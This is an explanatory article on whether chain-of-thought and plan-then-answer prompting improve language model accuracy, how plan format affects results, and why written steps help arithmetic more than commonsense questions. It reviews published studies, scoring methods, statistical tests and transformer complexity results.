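# Planning before answering: whether it makes language models more accurate, and how much the format of the plan matters

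## What does it mean for a language model to plan before answering?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, it can answer at once, work through the problem in writing and then answer, or write a plan and then carry it out. Researchers call the last procedure plan-then-answer. It became popular in 2023 as a refinement of step-by-step reasoning, and some developers now build it into agent frameworks, the software that connects language models to tools and to each other. These frameworks often need the plan in a fixed structure that a program can read. If the model doesn't follow that structure, it can fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

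Asking a model to plan can change its accuracy because the model reasons in writing, because it writes a separate plan, or because of the plan's format. Many published comparisons change two of these factors at once.

### Why text already written matters

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a long number may take several. The text the model receives is the prompt. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the computation on the slightly longer text. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is

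p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The text to the right of each bar is already part of the model's input. If the model has written "Alex weighs 498 pounds", the number 498 is now in that input, and the model no longer has to work it out while producing the final answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as one model sampling a series of steps and then an answer, in a single pass from left to right, with no separate reasoning component. A plan also affects the answer by becoming part of the input, and so does a mistake in the plan.

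The order of the text matters here, as an experiment in *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) shows. The researchers told models to state the final answer immediately and justify it afterwards. The justification comes too late to affect the answer, so any change in accuracy has to come from the instruction alone. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the accuracy of ten open models changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 percentage points compared with answering without a justification. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went from 11.5% to 13.7%. The same model does far better when it reasons before answering. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports 18.5% accuracy without reasoning and 85.4% with it. The two teams used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

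Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested one on 247 GSM8K questions, asking it to think step by step. The model scored 72.9% when it could fill in its response in any order, and 85.4% when it had to complete the text in consecutive blocks of 32 tokens.

### One problem in five conditions

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a short word problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. How much do they weigh together? Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so the answer is 125 + 498 = 623 pounds. The table shows how a model might respond in five conditions.

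| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the final number | 623 |
| Free response | Nothing | Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, so together they weigh 623 pounds. |
| Chain-of-thought | Reason step by step, then answer | Four times 125 is 500. Two less is 498, which is Alex's weight. 125 + 498 = 623. The answer is 623. |
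| Free-form plan, then answer | Write a plan in your own words, then solve the problem with it | Plan: find Alex's weight from Grace's, then add the two weights. Solution: 4 × 125 − 2 = 498, and 125 + 498 = 623. |
| Schema-constrained plan, then answer | Write the plan as a JSON object with a list named "steps", then solve the problem with it | The JSON plan below, then the same solution |

JSON is a common text format for data, built from named fields, brackets and quotation marks. A plan that software can read looks like this:

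```
{"steps": ["Multiply Grace's weight by 4 and subtract 2",
           "Add the result to Grace's weight"]}
```

The next plan contains the same reasoning, but software cannot read it:

```
{"steps": ["Multiply Grace's weight by 4 and subtract 2",
           "Add the result to Grace's weight",]}
```

The only difference is the comma after the last step. The JSON standard does not allow it, so a strict parser rejects the whole object and the program receives no plan. This is a formatting failure. A model can also produce valid JSON and still fail, for instance by naming the list "plan" where the program expects "steps". Depending on the software, the program may then query the model again, continue without a plan, or abandon the question. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the structure, prevents most such failures, though it may have drawbacks.

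The five conditions let researchers measure each effect separately, as the difference in accuracy between two conditions. Chain-of-thought minus direct answer gives the effect of reasoning in writing. A free-form plan followed by a step-by-step solution, minus chain-of-thought alone, gives the effect of the plan. A free-form plan minus a schema-constrained plan gives the effect of the format. This last difference is one case of the "format tax", which is accuracy with free text minus accuracy with a required format on the same questions. Comparing a schema-constrained plan with a direct answer mixes all three effects, so a gain from reasoning can hide a loss from the format.

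Wang and colleagues used a single prompt that told the model to "devise a plan" and then carry it out "step by step", so the plan and the solution came in one response. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, used a separate call to the model for the plan, then inserted the plan into the text the model saw when it answered. Their schema-constrained plans came from CrewAI, an agent framework that attaches the plan to the task description, while their free-form plans were added to the context outside the framework. The two conditions therefore differ in where the plan appears as well as in its format.

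### Two meanings of "no plan"

A study of planning needs a baseline without a plan, but researchers use the same name for two different baselines. In one, the prompt forbids reasoning and the model answers directly. In the other, the model receives only the question, with no instructions on how to answer. Current models usually write out their reasoning on mathematics problems even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the second baseline is often effectively chain-of-thought.

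*Answer First, Reason Later* measures the difference most clearly. It compares a model's responses to three instructions. The first allows only the final answer, with no intermediate steps. The second fixes the wording of the last sentence and leaves the rest of the response open. The third adds "Let's think step by step" to the second.

| Instruction | Responses with reasoning | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
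|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 0% | 4 | 45.7% |
| Only the last sentence fixed | 96.4% | 277 | 84.2% |
| Step by step | 100% | 284 | 85.4% |

The accuracies are for writing in consecutive blocks. The step-by-step instruction raises accuracy by about 40 points over the direct answer, but by about one point over the free response.

Studies of the same model also report very different gains from chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 58.8% on GSM8K when answering directly and 95.8% with chain-of-thought. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), the same model scored 92% on 500 GSM8K questions with a single plain prompt and 94% with chain-of-thought. But the plain prompt in that experiment also produced free-form solutions, so the model very probably reasoned there too, which would make the 2-point gain a poor measure of how much written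 reasoning helps.

Language models were already writing out steps without being asked in 2023. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) reports that when the only instruction was "Calculate:", ChatGPT gave short answers to easy sums but wrote out steps for long expressions. Its overall accuracy was 74% without a request for step-by-step work and 66% with one.

Reasoning models are trained to write a long reasoning trace before the visible answer, and some let the user switch the trace off. Studies that label this setting "no thinking" are testing less written reasoning, but not necessarily a direct answer. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 used 2,455 tokens per GSM8K question with the trace on and 261 with it off, which is still enough to solve a school math problem in writing. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 72.7% with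 the trace off.

The ambiguity affects the study by Orogat and colleagues, one of the few to directly compare no plan, a free-form plan and a schema-constrained plan. They describe their baseline as passing the task straight to the model without asking for a plan, and elsewhere call it a "direct answer". Their scores suggest that at least some models were free to reason before answering. GPT-4o mini scored 86.5% on GSM8K in this condition, while Sprague and colleagues measured 31.8% for the same model when it had to answer directly and 94.1% when it reasoned. Llama-3.1 8B scored 65.6% in the baseline, compared with 18.5% and 85.4% in Sprague and colleagues' two conditions. The studies used different prompts, so these comparisons are only strong hints. Two weaker models in Orogat and colleagues' study, Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-7B, scored only 13.0% and 27.0% without a plan, and their scores don't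 show whether they skipped the reasoning or reasoned badly. A prompt that doesn't mention reasoning lets the model choose whether to reason, so "no plan" may be a different condition for different models in the same table.

When a study compares planning with a free response, in which the model already reasons, it measures what the plan adds to that reasoning, so a small or negative effect is unsurprising. Comparing planning with a direct answer instead measures the combined effect of the plan and the reasoning.

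Writing out reasoning or a plan before answering may help the newest models less on easy problems, because their direct answers have become good. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 questions in the style of GSM8K. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 84% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 97%, so reasoning or a plan could raise GPT-6 Astra's score by at most 3 percentage points.

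### The three benchmarks

The GSM8K test set contains 1,319 school arithmetic word problems written by people. The problems average about 46 words, and each answer is a single number. In one of them, Courtney says a crowd has 48 people, and Kelly says that figure is 20% too high, so the true number is 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty lies in choosing the right operations and keeping track of the results.

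CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. Researchers normally use its 1,221 validation questions, since the answers to the test questions are not public. Each question has five options, so guessing gets about 20% right. One asks where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain, and the answer is waterfall. Answering requires no calculation, only seeing that water from a waterfall would fall into the cup.

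MATH has 5,000 test problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on topics such as algebra, geometry and number theory. A typical problem is to find the real numbers x for which √(x − 2) / √(5 − x) is defined. The numerator requires x ≥ 2 and the denominator requires x < 5, so the answer is [2, 5). Running all 5,000 problems is expensive, so many researchers use a sample of 500, known as MATH-500. Orogat and colleagues used 100 problems.

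The literature uses "symbolic" in at least three ways. Orogat and colleagues call MATH "symbolic" and GSM8K "numerical". Wang and colleagues reserve the term for small puzzles, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. Sprague and colleagues call any problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, which would include 12 × 4 and therefore GSM8K. Here "symbolic mathematics" means the problems in MATH, which often require transforming expressions as well as computing with numbers.

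### From a response to a score

To score a response on a benchmark, a program finds the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. Finding the final answer is trivial when the model answers directly but harder when it writes a page of reasoning, and researchers have several ways of doing it.

The simplest way to extract an answer is to take the last number in the response. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this automatically for GSM8K and counts only an exact match as correct. A response that ends with "together they weigh 623 pounds, of which Alex accounts for 498" would be marked wrong even if the correct answer is 623, because the last number is 498. Most researchers therefore also tell the model how to finish. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), the model is told to put its final answer after the marker "####" when it reasons step by step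 on GSM8K, and in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), it is told to put its MATH answers in a typeset box. Wang and colleagues instead sent the finished reasoning back to the model with a second prompt that asked for the number alone.

MATH is the hardest of the three to score because the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, "[2, 5)" and "2 ≤ x < 5" are equivalent, but a plain text comparison would treat them as different. Orogat and colleagues use a language model to check whether two answers match. This handles differences in wording, but any mistakes the model makes affect the scores.

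The tolerance of the program that extracts answers also affects how much a required format appears to reduce accuracy. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, 94.3% of the responses to the instruction about the last sentence used the prescribed wording, but the program recovered an answer from every response. A stricter program would have marked the other 5.7% as wrong, which would have looked like a weakness in the model. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their extraction for each model and dataset to keep the share of unreadable responses low. That is the right approach for testing whether a model can solve a problem. An engineer whose software needs valid JSON has good reason to count responses in the wrong format as failures, because the software can't use them.

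Conversely, a response can have the required format and still be wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. With one prompt, 62.6% of its GSM8K responses had the required format, but only 0.08% were correct, or about one question in the entire test set. The model copied the answer format from the prompt and filled it with repeated questions and fragments of web code.

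### When a difference is large enough to believe

An accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if researchers drew a new set of similar questions. For an accuracy of 80% on 100 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The true accuracy could easily lie between 72% and 88%, two standard errors on either side. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. For an accuracy of 95% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, it is 0.6 points. A 3-point difference between two prompts could therefore easily be due to chance on a sample of 100 MATH problems, but may well be real on GSM8K.

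When two methods answer the same questions, there is a better way to compare them. Most of the noise comes from the questions themselves, some of which are easy for both methods and some too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which method is better. McNemar's test ignores them. It uses only the number of questions that method A alone got right, b, and the number that method B alone got right, c:

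χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally good. For small counts, an exact version of the test is safer. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with chain-of-thought and 70 with a schema-constrained plan. If it solved 12 problems only with chain-of-thought and 2 only with the plan, the result is 100 / 14 ≈ 7.1, which is good evidence of a real difference. If the counts were 25 and 15, the result is 100 / 40 = 2.5, which is not good evidence. The accuracies are 80% and 70% in both cases, so readers cannot run the test unless researchers publish their results question by question.

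Sprague and colleagues used a related technique, the paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of questions and scores both methods on each set. They also lowered their significance threshold to 0.00027, because they made 182 comparisons (14 models on 13 datasets) and some would have looked significant by luck.

A model can give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. To measure this variation, Orogat and colleagues ran four models five times each on their 100 MATH problems, and accuracy varied by up to 4.1 points. They ran most of their other configurations only once, so small differences in their results, particularly on MATH, deserve little weight.

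## How much does step-by-step reasoning raise accuracy, and on which questions?

There is far more evidence on written reasoning than on plans or their formats. For models from 2023 and 2024, reasoning before answering raises accuracy on GSM8K by about 50 percentage points over answering directly. The gain on MATH is also large but varies more between models, and there is almost no gain on CommonsenseQA. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when two papers made the technique popular.

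### The first experiments

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) tested prompts that put a few solved examples before each question. Ordinarily, each example is a question followed by its answer, so the model answers directly too. When each example also included a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, the models wrote out reasoning before answering too. With eight such examples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

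On CommonsenseQA, step-by-step reasoning raised PaLM's accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 78.1% to 79.9%. It lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5%, and that of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, from 82.3% to 77.9%.

Even within arithmetic, the gain depended on the number of steps. PaLM solved 94.1% of a set of one-operation problems with or without step-by-step reasoning, but on a set that needs several operations, reasoning raised its accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. Small models gained nothing. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and concluded that the technique needs about 100 billion parameters. But by 2024, Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion, gained 66.9 points on GSM8K.

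Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. With the same version of GPT-3, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, while accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The CommonsenseQA loss grew from 4.2 to 8.6 points when they changed only the wording of the second prompt, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. They also found that much of the reasoning on CommonsenseQA was sound, or at least contained mistakes a person could understand. In one of their examples, the model failed because it could not narrow its answer to a single option.

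### What 110 papers reported

By 2024 many researchers assumed that step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompts help with any reasoning task. Sprague and colleagues checked this against published results. They started with the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The researchers categorized the tasks by their descriptions, without regard to the results. If a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt.

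| Type of task | Mean gain from chain-of-thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points (56.1% to 56.8%) |

Sprague and colleagues don't count the last row as a success for chain-of-thought, since it also uses more computation.

Several of the exceptions in "everything else" involve calculation. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. One of its tasks requires the model to count the steps in a set of walking directions, though it looks like a test of spatial reasoning. Calculation doesn't explain a few of the exceptions, including a private dataset on judging the quality of conversations.

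The review's average gain of 12.3 points for mathematics is far below the gains on GSM8K in 2022. The review averages over many models and many kinds of mathematics, and its baseline is whatever direct-answer prompt each paper used. If some of those prompts allowed the model to reason before answering, the review would understate the gain.

### Fourteen models on the same questions

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. They prompted each model to answer immediately and, separately, to reason first, and they checked that the models complied. With the direct prompt, the answer began on average within the first 40 characters on all three benchmarks. With chain-of-thought on CommonsenseQA, it began between 165 and 1,237 characters into the response, depending on the model. The models did reason about everyday questions, but doing so rarely made their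 answers more accurate.

The table gives accuracy with a direct answer, then with chain-of-thought, for six of the models and for the average of all 14.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9 → 29.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 | 54.6 → 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.5 → 85.4 | 13.8 → 47.2 | 74.9 → 68.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 20.7 → 87.9 | 13.3 → 53.7 | 79.0 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.8 → 94.1 | 24.3 → 69.6 | 83.9 → 82.5 |
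| GPT-4o | 58.8 → 95.8 | 35.2 → 73.3 | 87.3 → 86.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 → 96.1 | 34.6 → 63.8 | 84.3 → 85.1 |
| Average of 14 models | 32.1 → 84.4 | 21.7 → 49.3 | 79.2 → 77.9 |

Sprague and colleagues report that the largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but their full results include slightly larger gains of 67.2 for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o mini on MATH. On CommonsenseQA, nine of the 14 models did worse with chain-of-thought, four did better and one stayed the same. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 80% on 1,221 questions is about 1.1 points.

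On CommonsenseQA, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy most for Llama-3.1 8B (6.4 points) and Llama 2 7B (5.2 points). Llama-3.1 8B's drop probably reflects unreadable answers rather than worse reasoning, because the scoring program could not find an answer in 8.6% of its step-by-step responses, compared with 1.1% of its direct ones. If the program marked those responses wrong, the model's accuracy on the rest was about 74.9% with reasoning and 75.7% without.

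Unreadable answers can also create a gain from chain-of-thought. When the prompts included solved examples, Qwen 2 7B scored 7.4 points higher on CommonsenseQA with chain-of-thought than with direct answers, but 9.9% of its direct answers were unreadable, while all of its step-by-step answers were readable. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1 70B scored 85.6% with chain-of-thought and no examples, and 10.5% of its responses were unreadable. With examples, the unreadable share fell to 0.1% and accuracy rose to 96.1%. These differences are as large as many of the effects researchers attribute to planning.

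The exact wording of the request to reason matters less. Sprague and colleagues tried four common step-by-step prompts on Llama-3.1 8B, including the "devise a plan" prompt of Wang and colleagues, and average accuracy across seven datasets hardly differed between them. Adding solved examples didn't change the overall pattern either, with large gains on mathematics and little gain on commonsense questions.

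### The equals sign

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, chain-of-thought helps mainly on questions that involve equations. GPT-4o scored 83.4% with direct answers and 87.5% with chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the gain, and the two methods were almost equally accurate on the rest.

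An equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, but a better one than a question's subject. For example, chain-of-thought often improved accuracy on business questions, many of which involved sums of money.

Calculation doesn't explain every gain, though. Of Sprague and colleagues' 182 comparisons on knowledge, commonsense and less formal reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant improvement. Of those, 26 were on MMLU and a harder version of it. Many of the other 33 improvements were on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts, and on MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries. Both datasets were designed to require several steps.

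### A test from 2026

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) repeated the comparison on GSM8K and MATH with three models that have no built-in reasoning. Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses in advance, but already had some results for one model. The study limited direct answers to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH.

| Model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH | Gain on MMLU | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
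|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.0 | 67.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 53.9 | 55.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The datasets did not include CommonsenseQA. The closest substitute is ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, on which direct answers were already 82% to 95% correct. Kurtulush had predicted that reasoning would be useless or even harmful on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but the results don't support the prediction of harm.

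Kurtulush's study and that of Sprague and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1 8B on MATH, but they found very different gains from step-by-step reasoning. Sprague and colleagues measured a gain of 33.4 points, from 13.8% to 47.2%, while Kurtulush measured 58.6 points, from 4.7% to 63.3%. Both gains are large, but their size depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model. The two studies used different prompts and different rules for reading answers. Kurtulush also used only the first 800 questions of the test set, which may be easier or harder than the rest, and excluded unreadable responses when calculating accuracy.

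Kurtulush also sorted the questions by length of solution, using the number of calculations for GSM8K and the number of equations as a rough substitute for MATH. These are the accuracies of Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculations or equations | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain-of-thought | MATH, direct | MATH, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
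| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Direct answers become much less accurate as solutions get longer, while the accuracy of answers given after written reasoning hardly changes. The last GSM8K row covers only 14 questions, but the drop between problems with two or three calculations and those with four to six is based on more than 700. This pattern is a more precise version of what Wei and colleagues saw in 2022. An average gain on GSM8K therefore depends on how many long problems the sample contains.

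The models might have memorised parts of GSM8K during training. To check, Kurtulush used GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. Chain-of-thought still raised accuracy by 65.4 points for each of the two smaller models and 59.8 points for the larger one, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

When the study tested models on writing short computer programs, reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B by 23.2 points but lowered that of Qwen-2.5-7B by 28.7 points. Kurtulush doesn't explain the loss. An earlier draft had put the larger model's gain above its gains on mathematics, but the figure fell to 23.2 after a correction to how the scoring software read the programs.

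### Planning and carrying out the plan

A chain-of-thought does two jobs at once. The model decides which operations the problem needs, and it carries them out. Sprague and colleagues tried to separate the two by having models write a formal plan first. For mathematics, the plan was a short program in the Python language. For the problem about Grace and Alex, it could look like this:

```
grace = 125
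alex = 4 * grace - 2
answer = grace + alex
```

The program states every operation but contains none of the results. It is also a schema-constrained plan, because it has to follow the rules of Python to run. For logic puzzles, the plan was a list of statements in formal logic. Sprague and colleagues compared five conditions:

| Condition | Who writes the plan | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No written plan | The model, at once |
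| Chain-of-thought | No separate plan | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then direct answer | The model | The model, at once |
| Plan, then chain-of-thought | The model | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then external solver | The model | A Python interpreter or a logic solver |

The tests used GSM8K, a variant called GSM8K-Hard and two sets of logic puzzles. For many models and datasets, a plan followed by a direct answer produced less than half of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. To reach high accuracy, especially on mathematics, the model had to work through the steps in writing. In most cases, however, the external solver was more accurate than both conditions in which the model worked through the steps itself.

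Larger numbers make the reason clearer. If Grace weighed 7,318,249 pounds, only the first line of the plan would change, and a Python interpreter would still return 36,591,243. The interpreter can fail only if the program is wrong or does not run. A language model would have to multiply a seven-digit number by four, subtract two, copy the result correctly and add two long numbers, and a single wrong digit would make the answer wrong.

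GSM8K-Hard makes this change systematically, replacing the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard, and the average of all 14 models fell from 84.4% to 43.5%. Some of this drop could come from familiarity with the original questions, but in Kurtulush's test with changed names and numbers, accuracy with chain-of-thought moved by less than 7 points, up or down. The two studies used different models, but large numbers are probably the main cause of the drop. A solver can't improve much on GPT-4o's already high accuracy on the original GSM8K.

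The solver's advantage holds even though the software could not read some of the plans. Sprague and colleagues counted those cases as wrong on mathematics problems and guessed at random on multiple-choice questions. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the solver's prompts for the mathematics problems came from a different published method than the prompts used when the model executed its own plan, so the plans may have differed in quality.

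The older experiments of Wei and colleagues complicate the idea that written steps mainly help with execution. When they added a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the models' reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 1.7 to 3.5 points for the five models tested, so most of the remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors. They also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with a miscalculation, a mixed-up symbol or a missing step. In the other 54%, the model had seriously misunderstood the problem or written something incoherent.

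In another test, LaMDA wrote only an equation before its answer, which is close to a very short plan. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it reasoned in full. One problem asks for the total score of a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which sets up the problem incorrectly and also gets the sum wrong. When it reasoned in words, it correctly found a second score of 5 and a total of 9. Here the written steps helped the model find the right plan. The models of 2024 are much better at turning word problems into equations, which may be why execution appears more important in the later study.

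Neither experiment tests a free-form plan on a mathematics problem. Sprague and colleagues did test one on open-ended writing tasks, asking models to plan a response and then write it. Another language model graded the response but not the plan. The average share of good grades rose only from 71.5% to 72.3%, but the share for some models changed much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 79.3% to 91.4%, while Qwen 2 7B fell from 69.9% to 46.2%.

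### More computation, and newer models

A model that reasons first uses more computation than one that answers directly, because it writes many more tokens. Some of the benefit could come from this extra computation rather than the content of the steps. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by asking for a direct answer with several different prompts and combining the results, but they did not do this. The omission matters most for small gains like the 0.7 points in their review. Combining direct answers seems unlikely to raise a model's accuracy from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K.

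In a small test of whether extra tokens alone raise accuracy, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write one dot for each character in the problem's equation before answering. Accuracy was 6.4%, against 6.5% when it answered directly, so the dots did not help. But a row of dots is shorter than a full solution, and a model is unlikely to have learned to use one. Kurtulush accepts that extra computation would explain the 2026 results equally well, because this kind of model can do more sequential computation only by writing more tokens.

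Among the models tested by Sprague and colleagues and by Kurtulush, the strongest did not gain the most on GSM8K. Llama 2 7B gained only 22.7 points because its reasoning was often wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 33.9 because its direct answers were already good. The largest gains went to models of intermediate strength, which could solve the problems only by writing out the steps. All the models tested date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have since become even better at answering directly. Reasoning models also write out their steps without being told to, so a step-by-step prompt tests something different for them.

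## Why do written steps help with arithmetic more than with commonsense?

A likely reason is that a language model can complete only a limited number of dependent calculations before it writes each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next calculation from there. Arithmetic word problems usually need several calculations in a row, while a typical commonsense question doesn't. Mathematical proofs support part of this explanation, and experiments suggest it is broadly right but incomplete.

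### A fixed number of layers for every token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network transforms the result. The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. Llama-3.1 8B has 32, and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64.

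A calculation that needs a result from layer 10 has to happen in layer 11 or above, even at a later token. A longer question therefore lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but no more in sequence. Writing a token gets around this limit because the new token enters at the first layer, so a result that took all 32 layers to compute is available there on the next pass.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It sells 30 pens and divides the rest equally among 3 schools, each of which already has 5 pens. How many pens does each school have now? The calculations are 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66, 66 ÷ 3 = 22 and 22 + 5 = 27, and each one after the first depends on the previous result.

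| Response | Number the model writes | Calculations it must complete since the last written number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27 | 4, one after another |
| Chain-of-thought | 96 | 1 |
| | 66 | 1 |
| | 22 | 1 |
| | 27 | 1 |

By contrast, the CommonsenseQA question about catching river water in an upright cup requires the model to connect "waterfall" with water that falls from above. The model can check all five options at the same time, because checking "bridge" doesn't require the result of checking "waterfall". A written explanation produces no intermediate result that the answer depends on.

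On this account, the number of dependent steps matters more than the subject. Adding up eight prices is arithmetic, but a model can add several pairs at once because the order doesn't matter. StrategyQA questions involve no arithmetic, but they require combining several facts, which would explain why chain-of-thought often helps on them.

### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input's length, and some gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. A very large team could solve these problems in a fixed number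 of rounds, with everyone in a round working at once. Problems in TC0 include multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can and cannot compute. A transformer that answers directly, with numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length, can solve only problems in TC0.

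Some basic mathematics probably lies outside TC0. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows polynomially with the input, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can solve the task by answering directly. With written steps, five layers are enough for expressions of every size and four are enough for systems of equations of every size, and the width doesn't have to grow. Each line of the written solution to an expression carries out one operation and copies the rest.

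The proofs use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. The negative results also assume that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most experts believe this, but nobody had proved it when Feng and colleagues wrote. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC0 might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

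The length of the written reasoning also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Their proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified layer design. The table combines their results with others from the survey.

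| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

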